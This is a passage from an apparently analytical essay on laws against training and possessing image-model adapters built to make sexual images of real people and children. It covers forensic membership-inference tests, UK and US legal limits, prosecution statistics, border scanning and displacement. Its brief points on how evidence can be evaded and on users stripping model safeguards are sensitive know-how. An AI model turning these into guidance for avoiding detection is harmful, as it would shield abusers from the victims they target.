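It is harder to prove which photos the maker used. Privacy researchers have developed tests for this, called membership inference, which look for signs that a model has seen a particular example before. For a photo x, an examiner could calculate

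D(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapter(x)

where L_base is the base model's average error in predicting noise added to the photo, and L_adapter is the error with the adapter in place. Any photo of the person should give a positive D, because the adapter has learned the face. A photo from the training set should give a larger one, because the adapter has also learned details of that picture, such as the curtain behind the person.

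The examiner then has to decide how large a difference counts as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in 2024 that tests of this kind can't prove what a large model was trained on. A court would need to know the test's false positive rate, and nobody can measure that without building comparable models trained without the disputed example. This is much easier for an adapter. An examiner could train 50 comparison adapters on other photos of the same person in under 13 hours, at 15 minutes each. The comparison is fair only if the examiner knows roughly what settings the maker used. Even then, photos from the same afternoon may be too similar for the test to tell apart.

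A model sometimes reproduces a training picture, which is more persuasive evidence than a score. In 2023, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted more than 100 near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, mostly of pictures that appeared many times in its data. Adapter training also repeats its pictures many times, about 50 times each with 20 photos and 1,000 steps. If an adapter keeps producing the wallpaper seen in a photo that the victim sent to only one person, that would be strong evidence of where the photo came from.

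Investigators can't tell from the weights who trained an adapter. If a file on a suspect's disk has the same hash as one on a sharing site, the suspect has a copy, but thousands of others may have downloaded it too. To show that the suspect trained it, investigators need other evidence from the computer, such as the folder of source photos, unfinished versions of the adapter saved during training, or a training log with matching timestamps.

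For models of adults in England, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* doesn't cover possession, so a suspect who plausibly claims to have downloaded the adapter rather than trained it may have a defence. For child abuse generators, possession will be an offence once section 72 is in force.

### How often comparable offences reach court

Britain already has a law against possessing a means of abuse. Section 69 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it an offence to have any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. People have a defence if they had a legitimate reason for having the item, or if they hadn't looked at it and had no reason to suspect what it was. The maximum sentence is three years, and prosecutions in England and Wales need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

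A manual resembles a private adapter in that someone can keep it at home without anybody knowing. Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions for possession of a paedophile manual* counts the section 69 offences that reached a first court hearing:

| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | 10 | 15 | 30 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

That is 103 offences in six years, or about 17 a year. But *Economic Note 1008*, the Home Office's February 2025 assessment of the bill that became the 2026 Act, reports no more than one prosecution over the previous five years. The difference in periods is probably too small to explain the gap. The Crown Prosecution Service counted every charge that reached a hearing, including any that prosecutors later dropped. The Home Office used Ministry of Justice statistics, which normally list each defendant under their most serious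 offence. If prosecutors usually add the manual charge to a graver one, such as making abuse images, the ministry's count would leave out most of these cases.

The offence is rare by either measure. The Home Office reports that courts dealt with an average of 2,802 defendants a year for taking, making or distributing indecent photographs of children.

*Economic Note 1008* also expects the AI offence to be used as an additional charge. It assumes that people who have a model designed to make child abuse images are already making such images, so it estimates only how much longer their sentences would be. Over ten years, the estimated effect on prison places ranges from a reduction of 1.52 to an increase of 2.74, with a central estimate of zero.

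These figures are low partly because the Home Office assumed that only 0.02 percent of offenders use AI, based on data on abuse images found in 2023. Applied to 2,802 defendants, that share gives about one person every two years. The Home Office also assumed growth of 36 percent a year for the first five years, but the number still stays below three a year. The estimate was probably too low by the time the Act passed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says on its website that it found more AI-made ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its figures don't include material that stays on private computers.

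There is almost no experience yet of enforcing the new offences. The bill became law only on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* page. Prosecutors couldn't yet use section 72 in late August, and section 99 has applied only since 29 June. No charge under section 99 seems to have become public by early December, although a case could be under way without publicity. When charges come, the ministry's main statistics may omit many of them for the same reason they omit the manuals.

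Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several make it a crime to create such an image without clearly defining who counts as its creator. The person who typed the request plainly counts, but a court might or might not include someone who trained the adapter and gave it to that person.

### Searches of private computers

Police normally need grounds for suspicion before they can search a home, and training a model in private provides none. A government that wanted to find most of these adapters would have to inspect computers whose owners had given no sign of wrongdoing. It would also find adapters made for family portraits, actors' digital doubles and patients' voices, and would have to ask their owners for proof of consent. A parent who had made an adapter of a child for a birthday card, for example, would have to justify it to an official.

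Britain's new border power is a narrower form of inspection. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, border officers can require travellers to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse images. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the device's files with a police database of known images. It doesn't copy the files or show the pictures to the officer. Travellers who refuse without reasonable cause can be arrested, and officers can then seize the device for a full forensic download.

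The scan looks only for known material, so it intrudes less than a full search but would miss a newly trained adapter. It might detect one indirectly if the maker had kept known abuse images as training data, but it wouldn't detect ordinary photos of a classmate.

Results from trials of the scanner need some caution because they come from only about 21 stops. *Economic Note 1008* describes a pilot that ran for four days at each of two airports, with an average of 2.6 stops a day. Travellers refused 10 percent of the searches, and 30 percent of searches found indecent images of children. From this, the Home Office projects 3,719 possession cases a year across 13 terminals. Different results for a few travellers would have changed that projection by hundreds of cases.

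### Free expression and the home

In the United States, the Constitution may limit a ban on private possession, even of very harmful material. The defendant in the Instagram case argued that he had a right to keep the images at home. On 25 August 2026, the appeals court agreed and upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Lee relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the possession of obscene material in the home and a 2002 decision that rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual child abuse images. The judges said they had some concerns about where the Supreme Court had drawn the line in these cases but weren't free to redraw it.

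The ruling is narrow, because the government had conceded that the images showed no real child. A 1990 Supreme Court decision allows states to ban home possession of abuse images of real children. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain. A likeness model depicts a real person by definition, so a legislature could argue that it invades that person's privacy in a way that an invented figure doesn't. Nobody knows whether the courts would accept this argument for a sexual image of an adult kept at home, let alone for an adapter that contains no image. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law for generative AI.

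British lawmakers have more freedom than American ones. Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional rules behind the American decision have no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. European human rights law protects expression and private life there, but it allows proportionate restrictions on both. A ban on adapters made for sexual abuse would be much easier to defend as proportionate than a ban on all unauthorised portraits.

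Restrictions on supplying tools have fared better in American courts than bans on private possession. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is a form of speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A law against selling likeness adapters could rely on similar reasoning. It would help less with someone who had trained an adapter and shown it to nobody.

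### Purpose, suppliers and additional charges

Image models have many legitimate uses, and Kamachee and colleagues note that making consensual sexual pictures takes nearly the same abilities as making abusive ones, so a law can't sort models by what they can draw. English law has dealt with ordinary tools before by looking at the owner's intent. Under the Theft Act 1968, carrying a screwdriver away from home is a crime if the person means to use it for burglary. The later law on articles for fraud also covers things kept at home, as do the new generator offences.

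A purpose test spares most honest users, but it requires prosecutors to prove purpose. Safeguards in the base model can help with this, even if they are easy to remove. Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards let the law target people who deliberately get around them. If a developer has removed a model's ability to generate nudity, a suspect who trained one adapter to restore it and another to add a colleague's face, then saved both in one folder, will struggle to claim they only wanted to make portraits.

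Suppliers are easier to find than individual makers because they need customers. One supplier may equip thousands of people, so a successful case against it has more effect than a case against one user. During the passage of the 2026 Act, an amendment listed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers made clear that a service can count as a child abuse image generator. Without the amendment, a company that let people use such a model through a website might have argued that it had never supplied the model itself.

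A country has limited power over offenders abroad. Britain needs the other country's cooperation to arrest an adapter maker there, and that country may not treat the conduct as a crime. Payment firms, app stores and search engines can still cut the maker off from British customers, but these measures don't work on someone who gives the adapter away in a private chat.

Adding a training charge to an existing case avoids the search problem, because police already have the device. Tech Times UK's *Mall Worker Used Grok AI To Turn Photo of Teenage Girl* (2026) reports a Pennsylvania case in which investigators allegedly found AI-made abuse images and covertly recorded videos on seized devices. The allegations involve an edited photo rather than an adapter, but a similar search could also uncover adapters. A separate training offence would matter most if police found models of ten classmates but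 no finished pictures, since they might otherwise have nothing to charge. If they also found pictures, the extra charge might add little to the sentence.

### Friction when the models are already public

Kamachee and colleagues argue that restricting new image and video models can deter unskilled teenagers, even if it doesn't stop the most determined people. They make the same point about removable safeguards. They are answering a common objection, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that restricting new models achieves nothing because capable ones are already on thousands of computers.

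Their main comparison is with online piracy. They cite one study that found legal sales rose 11 to 14 percent when search engines removed links to pirated material, and another that found users moved to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. Pirated films remained available to anyone who kept looking.

The comparison with film piracy is limited because someone who can't find a pirated film can usually rent it. No legal service sells fake nudes of a classmate, so it is unclear what frustrated users would do instead. Both studies also concern measures by search engines, not the punishment of people who downloaded films at home, so they support making adapters harder to find more than they support a ban on training.

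Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early decisions have lasting effects, because people build on whatever is released first. A large public collection of web images, released in March 2022, turned out in December 2023 to contain child abuse images, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train models that people still use. This is a good reason to act before a model's release, but action is less likely to help with models that already have a large community around them.

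Evidence from bans on AI tools and communities is mixed. Users moved to other sites after both Reddit's 2018 ban and Civitai's 2025 ban, though most of Civitai's likeness models didn't reappear on Hugging Face. Some that did reappear stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to Kamachee and colleagues. In May 2026, they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. The words don't prove what a model does, and many of the results may not involve real people, but the search suggests that Civitai's ban left a large trade in sexual models in place.

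Gomes draws evidence of displacement from other fields. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The smugglers had far more money and motivation than a typical student with a grudge. The office workers are a closer parallel because the prohibited tools were free or cheap and easy to access, although the survey figure includes suspected use. A supervised alternative, such as a hosted service that checks consent, could keep honest customers, but it could not serve someone whose target would refuse consent.

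Kamachee and colleagues report that an American hotline for child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, even though much of the conduct was already illegal. This rise doesn't show that criminal law fails to deter, because the tools improved and spread during the same period and nobody knows how many reports there would have been without the law. In a widely cited 2013 review, Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. His conclusion suggests that a ban on private training would be a weak deterrent, because the likelihood of getting caught is very low, and that bans on selling, commissioning and uploading would deter more.

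Displacement can cancel much of whatever deterrence a ban achieves. If a share d of would-be makers give up training and a share s of those switch to another tool, the number of people making abusive images falls by

d × (1 − s)

Suppose a ban on training persuades 40 percent of abusers to stop training models, but three-quarters of those who stop edit a single photo instead. The number of abusers then falls by only 10 percent. If the law also covered edited pictures and companies blocked most requests for them, so that only a quarter switched, the number would fall by 30 percent.
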